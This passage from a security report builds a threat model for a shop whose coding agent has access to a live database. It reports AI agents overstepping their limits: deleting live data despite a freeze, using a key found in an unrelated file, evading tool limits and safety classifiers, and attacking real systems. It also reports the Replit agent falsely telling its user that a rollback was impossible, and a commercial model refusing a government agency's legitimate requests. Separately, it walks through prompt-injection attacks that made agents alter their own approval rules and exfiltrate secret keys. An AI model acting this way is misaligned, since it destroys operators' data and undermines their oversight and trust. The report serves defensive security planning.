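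Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would have to supply one for the output file. A user without rights to the billing records could not supply a capability for them.

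At the shop, a capability might be a function that can only widen the delivery-notes column. This would limit the damage well, but the shop still couldn't tell whose wishes a command served. The compiler received the user's file name in a separate slot, so its makers could attach the user's authority to that slot. A model, however, mixes everything it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues note that anyone who tracks the origins of data through a model can currently only assume that every output depends on every input. All the data therefore soon carries every origin label, which makes the labels useless.

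In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler recommends running the model's operations through the session of the user who made the request, so that the model can do no more than the user could. This suits a customer-service assistant, because the user has only a customer's rights. It protects less with a coding agent, because a developer asked for the repair and any action the planted text triggered would run with the developer's rights.

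### Three attacks on coding agents

Christodorescu and colleagues collect 11 attacks on agent products and identify the security principles that each violated. Three of those on coding agents used different weaknesses:

- Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit its own settings file. Planted text made it add commands to the list that ran without approval, or connect to a server that the attacker controlled. The violated principle is tamper resistance, which requires that an attacker cannot alter the components that enforce security.
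- Claude Code read a source file with hidden instructions, collected secret keys from a settings file, and sent them out inside a lookup of an internet address. Anthropic had required approval for many commands that contact unknown machines, but had mistakenly exempted `ping`, a simple network test. This violated least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task needs.
- Cursor read a malicious ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, and leaked secrets from the code or cloud keys from the developer's own files. It worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the Jira connection or for everything. This also violated least privilege, because the agent could read files that had nothing to do with the ticket.

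All 11 attacks also violated secure information flow, the principle that data should move only along permitted paths. Christodorescu and colleagues name no victims in these three cases, so they are evidence that the routes existed, but not of how often criminals use them.

The Amp case should worry the shop most, because the permission rules at step 6 protect the database only if the agent can't rewrite them. The other two attacks give the attacker a copy of the key. The attacker then no longer needs the agent, and nothing at steps 1 to 7 can help.

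### How often injections succeed

Developers and testers use two kinds of test, one that replays a fixed collection of attacks and one that lets an attacker adapt to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes both, run with tools from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. The fixed collection has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan selected these attacks from public contests because they worked on several models. The adaptive attacker is a program that Gray Swan trained and tested on the same 40 coding scenarios. The probes in the table below are detectors that inspect what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it.

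| Test and model | Safeguards specific to injection | Attempts allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, Claude Fable 5.1 | None | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% chance of at least one success |
| Fixed attacks, Gemini 3.7 Flash (best result from another company) | Any that the public service includes | 15 | 9.2% chance of at least one success |
| Adaptive coding attacks, Claude Fable 5.1 | None | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
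| Adaptive coding attacks, Claude Fable 5.1 | Probes | 200 per scenario | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Adaptive coding attacks, Claude Opus 5 | Probes | 200 per scenario | 18.21% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios |

The same model therefore looks nearly immune or badly exposed, depending on the attacker. Anthropic considers the adaptive test far more permissive to attackers than real life, since a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That is fair, but Jia and colleagues' attacker avoids some of that risk by practising elsewhere. The shop's exposure is probably somewhere between the two test results, though nobody can say exactly where.

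Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the adaptive test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Anthropic's classifier flags for possible cybersecurity misuse. The classifier redirected about 64% of requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This comparison could make Fable 5.1 look somewhat safer than it is, because the classifier may have sent the most dangerous requests to the older model. An organization that chooses Fable 5.1 should include the fallback model in its threat model too.

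OpenAI reported in October that its GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which arrive in outside material, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. About one in 35 therefore succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. *FrontierBreach*, an office-work benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the benchmark's table is already one release behind.

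Claude Code's default also changed in August to auto mode, in which an automatic check replaces most approval prompts. The check combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions. The coding results above include only the probes, so they may overstate the risk in auto mode. In Anthropic's browser tests, auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm's test of auto mode in Claude Code also found an attack success rate of 0.00%, but a researcher then got through in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

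Older rates are history, but they help explain the effect of repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. Some targets evidently fail within a few attempts while others withstand many, so the shop can't tell from an average which kind it is.

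In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had all failed. When the same model used a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. By September, a better-trained attacker was succeeding in most of its coding attempts against models without safeguards, nearly always against Opus 4.8 or a newer model. The tests differ, but a zero success rate seems to reflect the attacker's limitations at least as much as the model's resistance.

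None of these rates is low enough to protect a database that one command can delete, since an attacker can file another bug report with almost no effort.

### One command, three causes

Suppose that the shop finds the orders table empty, and the log shows that the agent sent the command with the shop's key. There are at least three explanations:

- An attacker steered the model with planted text.
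- The model made a mistake. It was trying to do what the developer had asked, within the limits it had been given, but was wrong about a fact.
- The model overstepped. It went past a limit by itself in order to finish the task.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, retells a developer's Reddit post about a July 2026 case of this mistake. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to that structure, to compare two versions of it. To make the comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds, and the agent gave it the address of the live database.

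Prisma reset all 22 tables. Users, reviews and almost 130 catalogue entries were lost, and two of the tables themselves disappeared because they were missing from the outdated files Prisma used to rebuild the database. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Part of the data was recovered from backups and other sources. The account comes only from the developer, but the technical explanation is plausible, and nothing in the account suggests that planted text prompted the agent's actions.

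The command was `prisma migrate diff`, and "diff" means a comparison, so a developer who glanced at it would probably have approved it. A rule that searched for words such as "drop" or "delete" would also have let it through.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is the best recent evidence of overstepping. It groups Claude's unintended actions into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

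The evasion of the fetch tool's limits is closest to the shop's situation, because an operator sets limits in the agent's own tools. The form submission is harder to classify, because Claude may have known that it shouldn't submit the form, or may have misunderstood what submitting it would do.

Press coverage made the episode sound worse than Anthropic did. Moon (2026) ran under the headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, while Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. Still, Anthropic took the episode seriously enough to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

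A model that oversteps can still be pursuing its assigned task. In September, Anthropic assessed some more serious incidents, in which models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models pursued no goal besides solving the exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Anthropic then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. This is evidence that the model wasn't simply mistaken about whether the systems were real, because correcting that belief should have stopped the attack.

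Reported rates of models overstepping vary widely by source. In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, monitoring found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely starting further agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The first figure comes from everyday use and the second from a test, and cheating on a task isn't the same as exceeding a permission. The shop shouldn't treat either figure as its own rate.

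The causes can also overlap. A poisoned example in a tool's description steers the model by causing it to make a mistake, and a planted sentence saying that the developer has already approved a deletion could encourage it to overstep.

### Party, component or conduit

Brauchler treats the model mainly as a conduit for its inputs. One slide reads "LLMs Are Agents Of Their Inputs", and by this rule a model deserves exactly as much trust as its least trusted input. Once the customer's bug report is in the input, the shop should treat any command the model returns as if the customer had written it. The rule is easy to apply, and under it the person who wrote the text is to blame for an injection.

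Brauchler also suggests drawing a matrix of sources, which supply text to the model, and sinks, which use its output. An attack needs a source that an outsider can write to and a sink that the outsider wants to reach. At the shop, outsiders can write to bug reports, the error log and package descriptions, and the most dangerous sink is the shell. The shop has to close or limit every route from a source that outsiders can write to to a sink they want to reach.

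The July case doesn't fit the conduit view. As far as Antipov's account shows, every input came from the developer or the developer's own project, and the model still gave Prisma the wrong address. The model therefore deserves at most as much trust as its least trusted input, rather than exactly as much, because its own errors and overstepping can lower that trust.

Another of Brauchler's methods, "Models As Threat Actors", treats the model as a party. The analyst replaces each model in the system with an attacker and asks what that attacker could do. This covers all three causes at once, without estimating how likely they are. The method is good for finding the worst case, but it gives strange answers to some of the five questions in the previous section. A contract can't bind a model, a lost reputation won't deter it, and the shop can't look up prices and ownership to learn what a model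 would gain from a deletion.

Christodorescu and colleagues treat the model as a probabilistic component of the trusted computing base. They point out that if a check correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. But they define the trusted computing base as something an attacker cannot influence, which excludes a model that reads strangers' text. Anderson's definition works better because it requires only that a failure of the component could break the security property.

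For the shop, it seems best to list the model as a component in the threat model, provided that the analysis assumes it could produce any output. The customer is then the adversary, and the conduit view shows how the customer's text reaches the model. This approach can also account for failures that nobody caused on purpose.

The case for calling the model a party would be stronger if models pursued their own aims. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found only attempts to complete the user's task. But in separate tests, the same model was among the best Anthropic had examined at completing hidden side tasks without detection, so the monitoring result is weaker evidence than it would be for a less capable model.

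### Defences that depend on the cause

Probes look for planted instructions, and in the July case there were apparently none to find. Limits on the key also protect against mistakes.

| Defence | Attacker steers the model | Model makes a mistake | Model oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key without permission to delete or reset tables | Works | Works | Works unless the agent finds another key |
| Backups that the agent cannot reach | Restore the data | Restore the data | Restore the data |
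| Classifier that inspects proposed actions | Catches those that look dangerous | Catches those that look dangerous | Catches those that look dangerous |
| Probe that inspects incoming text | Catches some attacks | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Clear label on the live database | Little help | Helps | Little help |

The exception in the first row matters because a model that oversteps, or one that an attacker is steering, might look for a way around a refusal, while a model that makes a mistake doesn't. During the training of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, some practice environments accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, and Anthropic found that this behavior spread to other environments. Restricting one key is therefore not enough if an administrator's key is in a file on the same machine.

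Unlike a probe, an action classifier doesn't depend on a theory of what caused the action. It still has to recognise that the action is dangerous, and `prisma migrate diff` looks harmless unless the classifier can also identify the database at the address. The database's own permissions apply whether or not anyone recognises the danger.

Some designs protect very well against steering but do little about the other causes. Brauchler proposes giving untrusted material to a model with few privileges and passing only restricted kinds of data, such as numbers, to a model with more. At the shop, one session could read the bug report and the log without access to the key, and return only the new column length, a number. A second session, which never receives the customer's text, would pass that number to the function that widens the column. The customer could at worst influence the number, and the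 function can reject anything above 2,000. Either session could still make an ordinary mistake, such as choosing the test database and leaving the live checkout broken.

The design also makes the agent somewhat less useful. Many repairs need more than a number from the bug report, and a developer will be tempted to let whole sentences through, even though each one reopens the route for attackers.

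After an incident, the shop does need to know the cause, because that determines whether it should block a customer and search for other planted text, label its databases, or restrict or replace the model. Anthropic's edited transcript suggests a way to find out. The shop can replay the saved input on a machine with no access to live systems, first without the outsider's text, then with a plain statement that the database is live. If the harmful command disappears in the first replay, the outsider's text probably steered the model. If it disappears only in the second, a mistake is more likely. If it appears in both replays, the model probably overstepped. The shop needs to run each version many times because a model's answers vary. The replays may also be less reliable if the provider has changed the model since the incident.

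Replaying an incident requires a complete copy of what the model read, including the customer's report and any addresses in the log. The shop would have to keep that copy on its own machines and send it only to companies that its second security property allows.

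## What should be assumed about the operator and its own staff?

That copy is only as safe as the operator's machines and the staff who run them, and most threat models assume that both are safe.

It is reasonable to trust the operator, because security properties describe what the operator wants to keep true. If the shop's owners close the business and wipe the orders database, they haven't broken a security property, because they no longer want to protect that data. Treating the whole organisation as an adversary would also leave few defences, since the operator can switch off every safeguard it runs itself.

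But the operator's good intentions don't show that it is competent. The operator is trusted in Anderson's sense, meaning that its failure would break the property, and it can fail without intending any harm. The shop never wanted an agent to be able to delete the orders, but it issued a key that allows an agent to delete them.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service that supplies the coding agent, the hosting and the database together. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent ran a database command anyway and deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. By Lemkin's account on X, the agent then said a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

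Development and live use shared one database, so the agent could reach the live records with the access it needed for ordinary work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said that it should never be possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

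The other deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Its agent ran in Cursor, a harness made by Anysphere, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains. With one request using it, the agent deleted the live volume and the backups stored there within nine seconds.

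Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token "is effectively root". In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that tokens can cover a whole account, a workspace or a single project, down to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the screen for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because these tokens can be limited by where they work, but Abdelwahab mentions none limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. (Third-party applications can get finer permissions by a separate route.) A token limited to staging would have saved the live database, but one created to manage the live project's domains probably wouldn't have.

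Crane published this account about 30 hours after the deletion. By then, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was reconstructing later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. Railway's dashboard had always allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

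When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected. A model generates such an explanation after the event, and the text may not describe what produced the command. If this explanation is accurate, the agent was wrong about the volume and also overstepped by using a key that nobody had given it for the task, so two of the causes in the previous section overlapped.

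| | Replit | PocketOS | The shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | The agent's ordinary database access | A token for web domains, found in a file | A cloud key issued for altering the database |
| Test and live systems | One database for both | Separate, but the token worked in both | The agent works directly on the live database |
| Backups | A rollback worked, although the agent denied it | In the same volume as the data | Of use only if the cloud key can't delete them |
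| Barrier to deletion | A written freeze | Written project rules | A prompt that automatic acceptance removes |

The written rules failed in both cases because nothing enforced them. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". During the incidents, neither operator knew what it could recover. The agent gave Lemkin wrong information, and Crane waited more than a day for Railway to say whether recovery was possible. Before it gives an agent any access, the shop can find out in an afternoon by creating a spare database, trying to delete it with the agent's key, and then restoring it.

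Both suppliers contributed to the loss. Replit used a shared database, while Railway deleted data immediately and offered an unclear choice of tokens. An operator still has to plan for such defaults because it loses the data when they cause a failure.

### Passwords in saved approvals

PocketOS's token was in a private file, but the security company Apiiro found in November 2026 that many developers had published theirs by accident.

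The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that when a developer answers a permission request with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file inside the project. The rule is sometimes a pattern and sometimes the exact command, including any password typed into it. Claude Code configures Git, the version control program, to ignore this file, but the instruction applies only on that developer's computer and has no effect once somebody has committed the file.

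Apiiro searched public repositories on GitHub and found 104,185 copies of the file, of which 1,122 contained at least one secret. It counted a value as a secret if an AI reviewer agreed and the value either matched a known key format or was a password or token beside the address of a public server. With older versions of the file, a related settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agent sessions included, the total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*). Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, so the number of usable ones is unknown, but one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

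About 1.1% of the current files contained a secret, but the risk rises as a file grows, and each saved approval makes the file larger. One in ten files above 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The shop's developers use the agent daily, so their files would soon be in the higher-risk group. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database.

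Lakera, another security company, scanned packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. bdtechtalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* reports that 428 of about 46,500 packages included the settings file, and that 33 of those files, or one in 13, held live credentials. The two samples are too different for their rates to be compared, but together they show that the file leaks by more than one route.

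Several parties share responsibility for these leaks. The developer approved the command, the operator allowed passwords in commands, and the vendor chose to store the text. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code wrote the full command into a project file by default. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed that file, so the agent may often have published it. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied that the team was considering a simple scan for secrets and a check in auto mode, but gave no date.

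The shop shouldn't rely on its existing scanner. Two widely used scanners both missed 215 of the 1,122 files, because they look for recognisable key formats and an ordinary password looks like any other word. If the shop finds a secret in the file, it should replace the secret before cleaning up the file, since old versions remain in the project's history and in other people's copies.

Cornelißen also advises developers to approve patterns instead of single commands. This keeps passwords out of the file, but a pattern that covers every use of the database program also covers deletions, which could harm the shop more than a leaked password. It is safer to have the command refer to the password by a variable name, or to use a credential broker, which holds the key outside the agent's reach.

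### How carefully developers approve

The shop's first property depends on a developer's approval, but the best measurements suggest that approval in its usual form is a weak safeguard. Most of these measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing permission prompts with an automatic check, so Anthropic had an interest in the result.

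Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The same users' 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans is more informative. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers rejected about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

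The testers worked in an artificial environment with no data of their own to lose, and a developer at the shop might take more care with the real orders table. But the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the decline during the session, which matches the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes among users.

These results also weaken an option from the start of this report, a second approval for destructive commands. If two developers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch

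$$1-(1-0.136)^2 \approx 25\%$$

and two tired colleagues who assume that the other one has checked would probably do worse. Adding a tester to auto mode would have helped even less. Testers stopped only six commands that auto mode let through, so the combination would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm at production level that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

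Developers seem to overestimate their own attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through them all. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A code review wouldn't reveal a deleted table, because the deletion leaves no trace in the code.

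Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than developers who didn't. Heavy users may simply hear of more incidents, and the sample wasn't representative. But the result gives little reason to expect a training course to solve the problem.

Even an attentive developer may lack the information to decide whether to approve an agent's action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports had both problems. Prompts show the command but not its effect, so a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

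Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. The advice makes sense if the review differs from the usual prompt. People rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they do read when a question is worth answering. The shop could let the agent work freely on a test copy and ask for approval only when a change is ready for the live database, with its effect stated in plain words. "This resets 22 tables in the live database" would have stopped the July accident with Prisma, which `prisma migrate diff` did not. The shop's own software would have to work out the effect, because a model that is wrong about the database would also describe the effect wrongly.

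### What six agencies ask of operators

On 1 May 2026, as CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, named here after the Australian agency that led the list of authors, is addressed to developers, vendors and operators. For an operator like the shop, the main requests are:

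- Never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.
- Limit each agent to the permissions its task needs, with credentials that expire when the job is complete.
- Isolate agents from one another, and give them no write access to logs.
- Require a person's approval before actions such as system resets, outgoing network connections or the deletion of critical records.
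- Let designers or operators decide when approval is necessary, and never the agent.
- Extend the agent's access gradually, monitor it, and prepare to reverse what it does.

Read literally, the opening request rules out the shop's arrangement, because customers' addresses are sensitive and the orders database is critical to the business. A shop that goes ahead anyway can still follow the other requests. An expiring credential might have helped PocketOS, where the agent found a long-lived token in a file.

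The agencies offer no evidence of how well human approval works, and the measurements above give reason for doubt. But their list of actions that need approval is short, which should limit the number of prompts. Auto mode fits the guidance less well. Anthropic's classifier is separate from the agent, but if the shop accepts the default, a supplier's model decides which deletions a person sees. Customers can add rules for actions the classifier must never approve, and the shop could include deletion from the live database.

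### Developers, administrators and the security team

"The operator" made several different mistakes in these cases, which different people would have had to prevent. In most organisations, at least three roles share the work.

| Role | Can do | Likely failure | Who or what can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Direct the agent, approve commands, save rules on their own machine | Approves unread, or leaves keys in files | An administrator who issues a narrow key |
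| Administrator | Issue keys, separate test from live, configure backups | Issues a broad key and forgets it | A second administrator, or a delay on deletions |
| Security team | Set rules for the agent, read logs, respond to incidents | Relies on a rule or scanner that doesn't work | Tests of the rules, and logs that the team can't alter |

The administrator deserves the most attention, even though the developer approves the agent's actions. A developer's careless approval can do only as much harm as the key permits, while an administrator with access to both the database and its backups can remove every safeguard in one session. Some hosts already support separating these roles. On Railway, administrators can restrict an environment so that other staff can deploy code to it without seeing its variables, which usually hold the application's passwords.

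The people described so far have all meant well, like the negligent insider in Apache Magpie's threat model. Reminders and confirmation prompts won't stop a malicious insider, who wants the safeguards to fail and will click "yes". In an example from the six agencies, a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it write access to every file. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, but here the person borrowing the agent's authority is an employee.

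The scenario suggests including a malicious insider in the threat model when the agent gives staff more power than they would have alone. If a junior developer has no access to the live database but can direct an agent that does, the shop has in effect given the developer that access without noticing. The scenario also suggests including an insider when one person could do damage that is permanent or can't be traced to them. At the shop, developer and agent use the same key, so a dishonest developer could delete an order and blame the model, and people might well believe it after two years of news about agents deleting databases.

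In a one-person business, the only possible malicious insider is the owner, whose wishes define the policy. What the owner can do still matters, because a thief with the owner's laptop can do all of it. Leaving insiders out of a threat model therefore removes a motive without reducing the ways to cause damage.

Giving the agent and each developer separate keys would solve the attribution problem with very little effort. Protecting against an administrator is harder because it usually requires dividing the power between two people, and a small company may have only one who understands the cloud account. A 48-hour delay imposed by the cloud company can partly replace the second person, as long as the administrator can't cancel it alone and someone at the company checks for pending actions during that time.

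### Whose assets are protected

All of this takes the shop's point of view. Other parties have their own assets, and they would classify the shop differently.

| Who is doing the analysis | What they want to protect | How the shop appears to them |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Its orders and its ability to sell | Well-meaning and fallible, with staff who may need watching |
| The cloud company | Its servers and its other customers | Whoever presents a valid key |
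| The model provider | People whom its model could be used to harm | A possible adversary |
| The shop's customer | Their address and their order | A point of control, and perhaps a curious one |

A model provider that wants to prevent cyberattacks can't assume its customers are honest, because criminals can open accounts as easily as legitimate businesses can. Anthropic's misuse classifier for Claude Fable 5.1 follows from this view. Such precautions can also harm honest operators. The classifier passed requests to an older model that injections could steer, which may have made those operators easier to attack.

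PocketOS was a victim of the deletion, but it was also a point of control for its customers, who hadn't chosen the token, the agent or where the backups were stored. It had every reason to protect their bookings and no wish to harm anyone, yet they still depended on it. Crane writes that some of them "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Data held elsewhere, in payment histories, calendars and emails, helped the businesses that weekend. A rental business that exported its bookings every night would have depended on PocketOS much less.

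The shop's customers can't do much of that, and privacy matters more to them than the database's survival. They might reasonably class the shop as semi-honest, meaning that it will deliver the parcel but may also use the address for advertising. The shop's second property is that names and addresses go only to companies the shop has approved. If the shop approves the router company without reading its terms, the property holds even though the address has gone to a company the customer has never heard of. A customer writing the property would have allowed only the companies needed to deliver the order.

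## When is a vendor or model provider a point of control without being an adversary?

The rental businesses that used PocketOS depended on a company that wished them well. The shop depends on its harness vendor and its model provider in much the same way. A test in two parts separates this kind of dependence from the threat of an enemy:

1. Assume that the party acts in the worst way its access allows, which includes doing nothing. If a security property breaks or the service stops, the party is a point of control.
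2. Look for a reason to expect the party to seek that harm. If there is one, the party is also an adversary.

The first part requires only a list of what the party can reach. It resembles Anderson's definition of a trusted component, but it also includes stopping a service, even though that may not violate any security property. If the provider closed the shop's account tonight, the order records would be safe and no address would leak, but the agent couldn't repair the checkout tomorrow.

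Deciding whether a provider is an adversary requires evidence about the particular harm. A provider could profit from serving a cheaper model but not from deleting the orders, so it can be an adversary for the first act and only a point of control for the second. A thief who wants the orders but has found no way to get them is an adversary but not a point of control.

Vyskočil and colleagues distinguish the vendor trust risk described earlier from "vendor dependency risk", the risk that a provider will close its service or raise its prices. They consider both unavoidable for anyone who uses commercial services. They classify these risks by the kind of harm rather than the vendor's motives, and a vendor with good motives can cause either kind.

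### What a vendor and a provider control

A provider can change the text it returns, keep data, and close the account. A vendor has means of control other than its updates.

| Party | Means of control | Worst use against the shop | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Automatic updates | New code runs with the agent's files and keys | Install a fixed version and wait before updating |
| Vendor | Remotely set configuration | Approval rules change without a new version | Set important rules locally and compare them with a saved copy |
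| Vendor | Telemetry (usage and error reports) | Commands or file names leave the machine | Switch it off and block its address |
| Provider | Model changes and retirement | The agent behaves differently, or requests fail | Ask for a fixed version and rerun a set of test tasks |
| Provider | Refusals | The agent stops halfway through a repair | Keep written instructions for doing the repair by hand |
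| Provider | Stored prompts | Old requests reach a thief or a court | Remove addresses before sending, and agree on short storage or none |
| Provider | Account suspension | All work with the agent stops at once | Set up a second provider in advance |
| Provider | Regional limits | Service ends when the shop moves or changes hands | Read the terms before a move or a sale |

Most of a vendor's points of control are ordinary product features. Claude Code installs its own updates and sends usage data to Anthropic unless the user turns these features off. It can also fetch an organisation's settings from Anthropic's servers, which saves administrators work but means their rules pass through another company's computers.

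A vendor can change who approves a command without touching the customer's files. Claude Code's switch to auto mode in August did this for users who had not changed the default. A threat model written in July would have been wrong by September if it relied on the old default to have a developer approve each command.

Providers usually offer fixed model versions, but a provider can still reroute a request to a different model, as Anthropic did with some requests sent to Claude Fable 5.1. The shop should record which model answered each request wherever the provider reports it.

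Model retirement is more predictable, and Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Regional limits can be less obvious. In September 2025, Anthropic closed its services to companies whose majority owners are based in countries it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The shop could lose the agent if its owners sold the business to a buyer based in one of those countries.

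### Four routes to harm without malice

**Error.** In 2025, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using a general commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's requests. The CDC didn't have the version Anthropic made for government customers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the episode in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and finds no sign that the CDC believed anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to remove the obstacle. The shop could meet the same problem if it asked the agent to fix a security hole in its login page, because a request to study a hole looks much the same whether the sender wants to close it or exploit it.

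In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to compromise the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon then published the altered version as an official release. The attacker's code contained a prompt instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon, a syntax error kept the code from running, and no customer's systems changed. Amazon withdrew the release and published a clean one.

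The update really did come from Amazon, so checking its source would not have helped. A shop that waited two weeks before installing updates would have skipped the bad release, since Amazon replaced it in about a week. A shop whose cloud key couldn't delete the database would have kept its orders even if the prompt had run. Waiting also delays fixes for known security holes, so the shop should make an exception for urgent fixes.

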